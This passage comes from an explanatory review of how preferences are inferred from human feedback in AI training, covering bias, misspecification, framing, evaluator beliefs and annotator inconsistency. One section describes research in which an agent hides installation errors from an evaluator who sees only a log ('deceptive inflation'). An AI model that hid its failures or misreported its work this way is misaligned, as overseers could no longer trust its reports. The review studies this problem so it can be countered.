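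Evidence about the procedure that produces choices goes beyond the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. But to interpret it, we would have to know what the parts of the procedure represent, which are not labelled in a brain. In the running example, an eye-tracker might show that the tired judge never reads the answers. This would be good evidence that her choice doesn't depend on their content. To conclude that the choice is an error, we would still have to assume that choosing without reading doesn't express a preference, such as one for finishing quickly.

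Theories of why biases exist could also supply a prior. Some researchers explain biases as efficient shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power, perhaps in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult, and that it wrongly assumes our goals are roughly those of evolution.

Perhaps the best objection is that people separate preference from bias all the time. We can often tell when a friend has made a mistake, and other friends usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. If people reach similar conclusions about one another, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

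On this reply, preferences can be inferred in practice, and one way to do so is to find out what people assume and build those assumptions into the inference. But agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. People who judge their friends may share a mistaken view of what counts as a mistake, just as the judges all responded to looks. We can't simply ask the person either, because what people say about their own errors is also behaviour and can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

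"Normative" covers different kinds of assumption here. Whether Alice is trying to win looks like a question of fact, although her call isn't enough to settle it. But whether the pleasure of being flattered should count in favour of answer A is a question of value, and even a complete map of the judge's brain might not settle it.

### A biased learner in a different world

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user with a simple, specific bias and find that choices alone still do not separate preference from bias. The theorem leaves open whether ordinary biases may be easier to detect, because it allows arbitrarily strange planners.

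In the model, the user is a gambler facing several slot machines, or arms. Arm k pays off with an unknown probability μₖ. The user updates their beliefs about each arm by Bayes' rule. To choose an arm, the user draws a random value for each one from their current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The observer sees which arms the user plays but not the payoffs.

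A user with a static bias perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v, regardless of what they already believe. To this user, arm k appears to pay off with probability

νₖ = uμₖ + v(1 − μₖ)

The equation for noisy labels also applies here, with perceived outcomes in place of recorded votes. Biechy and colleagues prove that the biased user acts exactly like an unbiased user in a world where the arms actually succeed with probabilities νₖ. The two users start with the same beliefs, so they choose each arm with the same probability the first time. Whichever arm they play, they perceive a success with the same probability, so their beliefs change in the same way. The same is then true of every later choice.

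In one example, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. Four arms that pay off 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time then seem to pay off 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. The false-alarm and miss rates of any test for the bias that uses only the choices add up to 100%, so the test does no better than a coin flip. In simulations of up to 800 choices, trained classifiers were right 50% of the time.

The third arm in this example is best in both worlds, because the equation preserves the order of the arms whenever u is greater than v. But the proof also works if u and v differ between arms, and then the bias can change the order. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between long, flattering answers (A) and short ones (B). A solves the user's problem 50% of the time and B 60% of the time, but the user mistakes 40% of A's failures for successes. A then seems to work 70% of the time, so the user comes to prefer it.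 The user would make the same choices if A really did work 70% of the time.

The theorem applies only when the observer does not know how well the arms work. In the simulations, an observer who saw the payoffs as well as the choices could tell the two users apart. Independent checks, such as running the code in an answer, could similarly expose the bias.

The theorem also doesn't cover confirmation bias, where users are more likely to misperceive a failure as a success the more they already believe in the arm. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a user may get stuck on an inferior arm forever. Because the user's chance of perceiving a success changes with their beliefs, an unbiased user in a world with fixed payoffs no longer matches them exactly. This doesn't prove that choices reveal the bias, since some other unbiased user might match. Biechy and colleagues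 show that an observer who interferes with the payoffs can identify confirmation bias, but whether passive observation is enough is still an open question.

### Learning the bias along with the reward

A bias can help us infer preferences if we know what it is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which two rewards lie on either side of a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell from their behaviour which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so if we know that the person is an optimist, we learn more from their choice than from a rational person's.

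When we don't know the bias, we can try to infer it from a short list of candidates. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allow for false beliefs, random noise and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that, so people may abandon their plans when a temptation is close. Some people in the model foresee this and others don't.

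In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. But the person takes a long detour to the café that avoids passing the doughnut shop. A model that does account for temptation can explain the detour as self-control, and gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

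Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split and only weakly supports the model. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model makes the same assumptions about temptation as people do. One assumption is that the preference is the utility before discounting. Someone who thinks that a pleasure is worth more because it is immediate could read the same choices as a preference for doughnuts.

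The inference also depends on the list of biases being right. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, try to do without a list by training a neural network to imitate the planner. They assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, which prevents the planner from being completely different each time. This doesn't exclude the reversed account, since someone could pursue −R badly on every task. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

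- We know the person's reward on some of the tasks. These tasks serve as anchors, so the network can learn the planner from them and use it to infer the other rewards.
- The person is close to optimal. The network starts by imitating a perfect planner and then adjusts to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested the method on simulated people moving around small grids, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. For each method, they measured how much of the maximum reward a machine would obtain by pursuing the inferred reward:

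| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards on 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner starts near optimal | 86.4% |
| Neither assumption | 2.6% |
| Fixed assumption that people choose with random noise | 79.7% |
| Fixed assumption that people are optimal | 67.0% |

Learning the bias therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with an assumption that ruled out the reversed account. The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For people who were optimal, an exact planning model achieved 98%, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner isn't yet practical and that researchers will still need to rely on known biases. Better networks could close the gap with exact planning, but researchers would still need an assumption that rules out the reversed account.

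Assuming near-optimality isn't enough by itself either. In the example of the tired judge, the greedy account, in which she wants A when tired and B when rested, makes her perfectly optimal. To prefer the length-bias account, we also have to restrict the reward, for instance by assuming that what she wants doesn't change with tiredness. In their simulations, Shah and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on where the person is, which rules out a reward for doing whatever the person did. Such a restriction is a normative assumption because it treats some of the person's choices as mistakes.

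### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Any model of how preferences lead to behaviour will be somewhat wrong. Skalse (2025) observes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences.

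Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. One of these models, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where β controls how consistently people choose the better option. For a choice between two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable noise level. If β is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, but no other error in the model is guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking.

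We can be wrong about much more if we only want to find the best policy. People only need to take each action at least sometimes and the best one most often. In the running example, this condition rules out length leading most people to choose the worse answer. A model in which people always choose optimally tolerates no error.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a model with small errors is not guaranteed to lead to similar policies, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 (the rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (the rewards are exact opposites). In any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, some pairs of almost opposite rewards produce almost identical behaviour.

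When people choose between A and B almost equally often, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. If people choose A 50.1% of the time, Boltzmann rationality implies that A is better, and at 49.9% it implies that B is. An error of a few points couldn't reverse a 70% majority. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so a reversal is the largest possible error even if little is at stake. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every reward, but it doesn't establish how often large errors occur.

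A slightly wrong discount rate can also cause large errors. Suppose a person values a reward one step away at 91% of its immediate value, while the model assumes 90%. Going on a trip gives them a reward of 910 now and a penalty of 1,000 at the next step. The person is indifferent, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. The model values the trip at 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10, so it has to infer a hidden penalty of 10 to explain the indifference. If everything else the person cares about is worth around 1, this error dominates the inferred preference.

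Skalse and Abate prove that such cases exist however close the two discount rates are, as long as actions affect what happens next. They prove a similar result for errors about the probable consequences of actions. For example, a gamble to win or lose 1,000 has an expected value of zero at even odds, but 20 if the chance of winning is 51%.

Both examples depend on large gains and losses that almost cancel. We could exclude them by assuming that people's rewards don't have this structure, and Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions as a possible remedy. But the person's true reward has to satisfy the restriction, and the choices can't confirm that it does. The discount rate matters less for a single comparison between two answers, because the vote usually has no later consequences for the judge. It matters more when developers infer preferences from long conversations or from which products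 people keep using.

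## Experiments, changed framings and models of what the judge believes

A developer can collect different evidence instead of assuming limits on what people might want. They can change the results of people's choices, present the same choice in more than one way, or find out what judges believe about what they are judging. Any of these methods can distinguish between accounts that predict the same passive data, but each needs a new assumption.

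### Forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues, who proved that a static bias can be invisible to a passive observer, also show that an observer who interferes can detect confirmation bias. The user again chooses repeatedly between options that sometimes work. A user with confirmation bias notices every success, but if they expect an option to work with probability m, they recognise a failure with probability at most

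C(1 − m)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. A user who trusts an option completely therefore never notices it failing. The test depends on this assumption.

The observer picks an option that the user trusts and makes it fail several times in a row. In the main simulation, the user starts as if they had seen the option succeed five times and fail once, so they expect it to work 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user lowers this estimate to 5/22, or 23%. A biased user who mistakes all 16 for successes raises it to 21/22, or 95%. The user expects the other options to work 33% and 38% of the time, so their next choice will probably show whether they are biased.

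Biechy and colleagues prove that the test can reach any target error rate if the user is confident enough at the start. They also give a formula for a sufficient number of failures. For a 10% error rate in this simulation, the formula gives 260 failures, but 16 were enough to classify 95% of users correctly.

In a gentler version, the observer lets the user choose freely and makes the trusted option fail only when the user picks it. This version took 27 rounds. Unbiased users had about 10 forced failures instead of 16, because they soon stopped choosing the option. Biased users kept returning to it, so they experienced most of the failures.

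The simulated bias is extreme, since with this simulation's values of C and p the user initially recognises only one failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that the user initially recognised one failure in nine, the forced test still worked after 24 rounds, but the gentler test had not reached the target after 600.

They also tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as both user and observer. As a user, it was told that an option had a good track record and then shown that option failing. It reported the failure as a success at most 35% of the time, so its bias was much weaker than the simulated ones. As an observer, it did no better than chance when given only users' choices. When also given the forced failures, it classified at most 68% of users correctly. Its confidence scores were more informative, at best ranking a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the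 time.

Forcing failures doesn't reveal every static bias. If a user overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure, they respond to forced failures exactly as an unbiased user would. A user who mistakes some failures for successes does respond differently. The user in the previous section's example mistook 40% of A's failures for successes, so if A always failed, they would come to think that it worked 40% of the time, whereas an unbiased user would conclude that it never worked. How to identify such biases reliably is still an open question.

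The test also assumes that users care only about whether an option works. Someone who still chooses long, flattering answers after 16 failures may enjoy the flattery. Treating their persistence as a bias is a normative assumption, and observing their choices after more failures would not test it.

Undetected confirmation bias can reduce the reward users receive. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones. But Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 consecutive failures would frustrate real users and might drive them away. They argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and should test for bias only with users' consent, when little is at stake, and with counter-evidence that users can verify.

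### Presenting the same choice in two ways

A less disruptive experiment changes only how the choice is presented. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious way to interpret the results. Roughly, they rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The tired judge from the previous section picks A when tired and B when rested, so if tiredness counts as part of the framing, A and B remain unranked. Under weak assumptions, this ranking has no cycles, and no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices.

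This approach requires seeing how each person chooses under every framing, and it can't rank two options if the person's choice between them changes with the framing. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, need only one choice per person, but they make stronger assumptions.

Suppose that one answer on the comparison form is already ticked, and that the developer decides at random which one. When A is the default, 70% of judges choose it. When B is the default, 50% choose A. Suppose also that the default can attract people but never puts anyone off. Then anybody who chooses A when B is the default would choose A either way, and these people are 50% of judges. By the same reasoning, 30% would choose B either way. The remaining 20% choose whichever answer is the default:

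| Share of judges | A is the default | B is the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Choose A | Choose A |
| 30% | Choose B | Choose B |
| 20% | Choose A | Choose B |

So 80% of judges choose consistently, and 62.5% of those judges (50/80) choose A. We know this even though we can't tell whether any particular judge who followed the default would have chosen the same answer without it.

To infer preferences from these choices, Goldin and Reck assume that people who would choose the same answer under both framings want that answer. They also assume that the framing doesn't change what people want. Somebody who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes which one they would enjoy.

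These assumptions don't restrict what the inconsistent judges want. If a fraction x of them want A, the share of all judges who want A is

50% + 20% × x

The share of the population that wants A is therefore between 50% and 70%. It is 62.5% only if the inconsistent judges want A at the same rate as the rest. They may not, for instance because people who care little about a choice are more likely to accept the default. If those who want A care a lot and those who want B hardly care, most of the inconsistent judges will want B. If only a quarter of the inconsistent judges want A, the population share is 55%.

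Goldin and Reck studied data on employees' pension plans, where the default was either to enrol or not to. They found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol, so we can't assume that consistent choosers represent everyone.

One way to choose a value within the range is to compare similar people. Suppose half the judges are experienced, and 55% of them choose A whichever answer is the default. New judges choose A 85% of the time when it is the default and 45% when it isn't. Among consistent new judges, A's share is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If inconsistent new judges want the same things as consistent new judges, the population figure is the average of 55% and 75%, or 65%. Assuming that inconsistent judges resemble consistent judges with the same experience is weaker than assuming that they resemble all consistent judges, but we can't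 use the votes to test either assumption.

Another way is to make judges less sensitive to the default without changing what they want, perhaps by giving a random group of them more time. Goldin and Reck call this a decision quality instrument. Suppose that, with more time, 66% choose A when it is the default and 58% when it isn't. The range for the share who want A narrows to between 58% and 66%. Consistent choices of A rose by eight points and those of B by four, so two-thirds of the judges whom the extra time made consistent want A. The 8% who are still inconsistent may differ from the judges who responded to the extra time.

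The range can be much wider if some judges distrust defaults and choose the other answer. If 10% do this, the same 70% and 50% result when 40% always choose A, 20% always choose B and 30% follow the default. The data fit any share of these contrarians from zero to 30%. Across those possibilities, at least 62.5% of consistent choosers want A, but the share of the whole population that wants A could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Most people could want B even though A gets at least half the votes under both framings.

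Asking each judge twice, once under each framing, would reveal any contrarians, though seeing the first framing may affect their answer to the second. Random slips would be harder to interpret. If everyone wants A but slips 30% of the time when A is the default and 50% of the time when B is, A still gets 70% and 50% of the votes. If the slips are independent, 15% of judges would choose B both times without wanting it.

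The comparison also doesn't remove a bias that operates under both framings. If A is longer than B whichever answer is the default, the 62.5% may include people who always choose by length. Changing the length as well wouldn't settle this, because a longer answer may also be more useful, as in the lawyers' comparisons.

### When judges see only part of what happened

Judges can also make mistakes because they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI agent did. An evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected values of the possibilities, so the feedback depends on how good the behaviour looks.

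In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then decides whether to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. If the installation fails, the agent can suppress the error message, leaving the same log as if it had stopped after installing the drivers. The table gives the values when the evaluator thinks that these two possibilities are equally likely:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
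|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA successfully | 11 | 11 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Fails and logs the error | −4 | −4 |
| Fails and hides the error | −5 | −2 |

If half of attempts succeed, logging errors is worth 3.5 on average and hiding them is worth 3. But to the evaluator, hiding them appears to be worth 4.5. Standard training treats the apparent value as the true one, so it teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". To prevent it in this example, the evaluator would have to be at least 83% sure that a log without a CUDA message means the agent hid an error.

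Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But to an evaluator who is 90% sure that the resulting log hides an error, stopping seems worth −4.4. Training then favours an attempt with full logging, which is worth −2.5, because the full log shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is "overjustification", in which the agent gives up value to make a better impression.

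Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever the best-looking behaviour is not among the truly best behaviours and the truly best behaviour is not among the best-looking ones. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

### Using a model of the judge's beliefs

If we know what the evaluator believed the system was doing, we can treat the feedback as a judgement of that behaviour instead of the actual behaviour. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought that it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval was evidence that they wanted the robot to grasp it, but training rewarded the hand for being in front of the ball.

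This can be enough to recover the true values. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on. After Python installs, the log adds nothing if NumPy installs successfully or if the agent doesn't try to install it. Suppose that the feedback gives these values:

- doing nothing, 0
- failing to install NumPy without Python, −1
- installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, 0.

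If values add up over the steps, Python alone must be worth 1. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with only the Python message means that NumPy is installed too, and values that log at 5.5. Then

0.9 × value of both + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5

so Python and NumPy together are worth 6.

The calculation assumes that we know the evaluator's beliefs and that values add up over the steps. Lang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, comparisons determine the value of every sequence of events up to an added constant and an "ambiguity". The ambiguity is the set of changes to the values that would leave the evaluator's expectations the same for every possible log. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity.

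The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only their average value, 11. The values could both be 11, or success could be worth 1 normally and 21 when the agent is set to hide errors. With the second pair of values, training would favour hiding errors even though the belief model is correct.

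Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four simulated settings. Standard training never found the best behaviour, but training with the correct belief model found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback left an ambiguity there too.

We rarely know exactly what an evaluator believes. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred values, but how small it has to be depends on the beliefs. In the NumPy example, assuming that the evaluator is 91% sure instead of 90% changes the inferred value from 6 to 5.9. If the evaluator is only 1% sure that NumPy is installed and we assume 2%, the same one-point error changes the inferred value from 6 to 3.5.

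We can't tell from the feedback which belief model is right. A value of 5.5 for the log fits an evaluator who is 90% sure that NumPy is installed and values the pair at 6, but it also fits one who is 45% sure and values the pair at 11. We would have to learn the belief some other way, for instance by asking the evaluator what they think happened.

People also can't realistically assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modelling their beliefs about features instead. Each feature has a weight, and the judge takes a weighted sum of the features they think are present. If we also know the true features, we can apply the same weights to them.

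Suppose the judges in the running example care about accuracy and warmth. They think A is one unit warmer and one unit more accurate than B, but it is only warmer. A's 70% win rate implies that the two weights add up to about 0.85. If warmer answers always seem more accurate to the same degree, we can't determine each weight from the feedback. But suppose the judges also compare equally warm answers whose accuracy they can check, and an answer that is one unit more accurate wins two-thirds of the time. Accuracy then has a weight of about 0.69 and warmth about 0.15. Judges who knew that A was only warmer would choose it about 54% of the time. If they knew it was also one unit less accurate, they would usually prefer B.

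Lang and Forré call a belief model "complete" if it leaves no ambiguity about the true values. One sufficient condition is that we can build the true features of every case by adding and subtracting multiples of the features judges think they see. The accuracy checks help by making judges' beliefs about accuracy vary separately from their beliefs about warmth.

A belief model is useful only if it is easier to find than the preference itself. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", can represent any preference and any feedback. But to use it, we would need to know how much goodness each answer really has, which is what we wanted to find out. They prove that we can replace the true belief model with another that is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. They suggest building such a model from the internal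 features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

Even a perfect belief model corrects only errors that come from false beliefs. If judges know that A's extra length adds no information and choose A anyway, the model treats length as something they want.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Judges may see everything an AI did and still disagree about what it will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that always drives perfectly. A judge who overestimates how well the car drives may recommend the short road, and training may then produce a car that takes it and falls off the cliff.

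A preference for the short road could therefore reflect either a strong desire to save time or a high opinion of the car. Suppose the time saved is worth 1. A judge who puts the chance of a crash at 1% and its value at −15 will value the short road at 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 more than the long one. So will a judge who puts the chance at 0.1% and the value at −150. Both will choose the short road 70% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If the true chance is 1%, the second judge would be better off with the long road.

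Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect feedback by showing 259 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car drive safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then chose between a faster drive and a more cautious one in 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed the car driving legally.

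After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group, using only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the more cautious average score. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

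The experiment shows that the videos affected people's choices, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs about the car were the reason. GPT-4 did rate comments from participants who had seen the crash as more critical of the car's abilities. But watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of that car.

A judge's correct beliefs don't always produce the best training result either. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that moves around a grid near a cliff and sometimes takes a random step. When half its steps were random, training on labels from a judge who knew this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels from a judge who expected no random steps. But when 10% were random, labels from the judge who expected none gave a higher return, 3.1 compared with 1.5 for labels from the judge who knew the true rate.

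Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges how the AI actually behaves before asking for their preferences. This could reduce the need to model mistaken beliefs, if the examples are representative. A developer who showed only the car's best drives would be manipulating the feedback. Judges may also need to see new examples as training continues, because what matters is how the car will drive after it learns from their choices.

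## Do annotators hold the preferences being estimated

A preference can be identified only if it exists, but an annotator may have no view about answers A and B before being asked to compare them. Behavioural scientists distinguish two such cases. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

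### Preferences formed while answering

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambles. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in which players considered two bets:

- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, but the first has a better chance of winning and the second has a larger prize. Players chose them about equally often, but when asked to name a selling price for each, they asked more for the second about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the first bet, 87% asked more for the second. A likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

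If players had a fixed preference and both methods measured it accurately, the two methods would give the same ranking. Slovic points out that calling the second bet "overpriced" doesn't imply that the choices are correct and the prices are wrong. But two later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The two bets are also equally good on average, so the result is better evidence about close decisions than about clear ones.

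If judges construct their preferences, it is less clear what recovering them would mean. Suppose judges who have just been thinking about thoroughness pick response A 90% of the time, and judges who have just been thinking about clarity pick it 50% of the time. With equal numbers of each, A gets 70%. If three-quarters have been thinking about thoroughness, A gets 80%. On this view, there is no underlying rate that either figure could measure more accurately.

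A developer can still define a target, though choosing one requires a normative assumption. The target could be the average judgement over a stated range of circumstances, which feedback collected in those circumstances would identify. It could also be the judgement people would reach after careful thought, which quick comparisons don't reveal.

### What a repeated question can show

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. He concluded that they had no real attitude. Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that vague questions explain nearly all of the inconsistency.

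Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations. In 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. Improving the wording made little difference. In another experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better candidate for them and the country, then asked them to vote for A or B for each of four offices. About 45% mixed their votes. Jenke and King attribute this to randomness intrinsic to human decisions, but some people may have deliberately split their votes as a hedge. In either case, someone with a good reason to prefer A may still sometimes pick B.

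Repeating the question adds information in the running example. If every judge independently picks A 70% of the time, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% will change their answer. If the population is divided and everyone reports faithfully, nobody will. But suppose 23% change. At least two accounts fit:

| | Some have no preference | Everyone has a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 47% always pick A, 7% always pick B, 46% pick at random | 77% want A, 23% want B, all pick what they want 87% of the time |
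| Pick A each time | 70% | 70% |
| Pick A both times | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Change their answer | 23% | 23% |

Nearly half the judges have no preference in the first account, but every judge has one in the second. Two answers per judge aren't enough to tell which account is right. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note a similar problem with interviews, where two aren't enough to tell a real change of attitude from random fluctuation. Ten answers per judge could be enough if people didn't remember their earlier answers. Many judges would pick each answer about half the time if the first account were right, while most would pick the same answer at least eight times if the second were.

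Asking annotators the same question more times wouldn't show where a stable answer comes from. Jenke and King note that lasting dispositions and judgements formed when needed are observationally equivalent. An annotator who always picks the longer response out of habit would also pass any consistency test.

Preferences between AI answers can be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when their original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers again after a delay, and their ratings changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the results fit the idea that people's perceptions are more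 stable than their preferences.

Methods that correct for unreliable annotators usually can't detect when an annotator has no preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, as the Dawid–Skene model does. It assumes that every comparison has a true preference, so it treats an annotator who has none as inaccurate.

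### Inconsistency in two feedback datasets

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that developers should check whether responses are preferences before combining them. It places responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about a person's values, through constructed preferences, which carry some, to genuine preferences, which carry the most. A further category, measurement artefacts, covers failures such as misunderstanding the task.

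Their diagnostics repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare answers to different questions about the same value. They treat answers that change over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording as a sign of constructed preferences. They acknowledge that consistent answers don't rule out every problem. For example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass even if the developer meant something else.

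Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored replies from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Both used 100-point scales. The researchers counted an inconsistency when the same person gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart.

In PRISM, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. The overall rate is less clear. It is 20% of 683 pairs in the main results, but 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same thresholds.

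In PluriHarms, the rate of inconsistency was 36% (240 of 673 observations), but this overstates the problem. The observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues expected. The other three pairs are better evidence because their prompts differ only in wording. In those pairs, 29% of the paired ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

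PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical material. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

This classification depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the material. They counted all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and most of those on value-laden topics as constructed preferences. This distinction can't be drawn from the scores alone, since carelessness or a change in how someone uses the scale could produce the same numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass those checks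 and still rate a greeting carelessly. Because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings, it can't show how common non-attitudes are.

### Whose ratings the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results support a smaller figure. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the cut-off for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Adding the two gives 18.7%, which may explain the published figure. Some of the changes may also be due to chance differences between such small samples.

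The filter doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers, either. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it calculates

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

A high ratio means that the annotator gave very different ratings to prompts on the same theme. The annotator may have had good reason to, because Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately included prompts in *PluriHarms* that range from harmless to clearly harmful.

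Suppose one annotator rates all five prompts in a theme 90, while another rates three of them 10 and two of them 90. If both use 10 and 90 equally often across the whole dataset, their ratios are 0 and about 1.2. The filter would treat the second annotator as much less consistent, even if each annotator always gave the same prompt the same rating.

The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and an annotator's inconsistency correlated with their average rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. But the same pattern could arise if strict annotators rate everything on a sensitive theme as harmful, while permissive ones object only to the worst prompts. If so, removing the permissive annotators would replace one set of values with another.

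The filter doesn't seem to target particular demographic groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics explain almost none of the inconsistency. Li and colleagues did find that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, but annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

A filter based on exact repeats would be a better test of stability, but it would still remove people who are torn between two reasonable considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such people can provide useful data. They say that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be defensible. It is not yet known whether any of these filters produces better reward models.

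### Choices that people do not recognise

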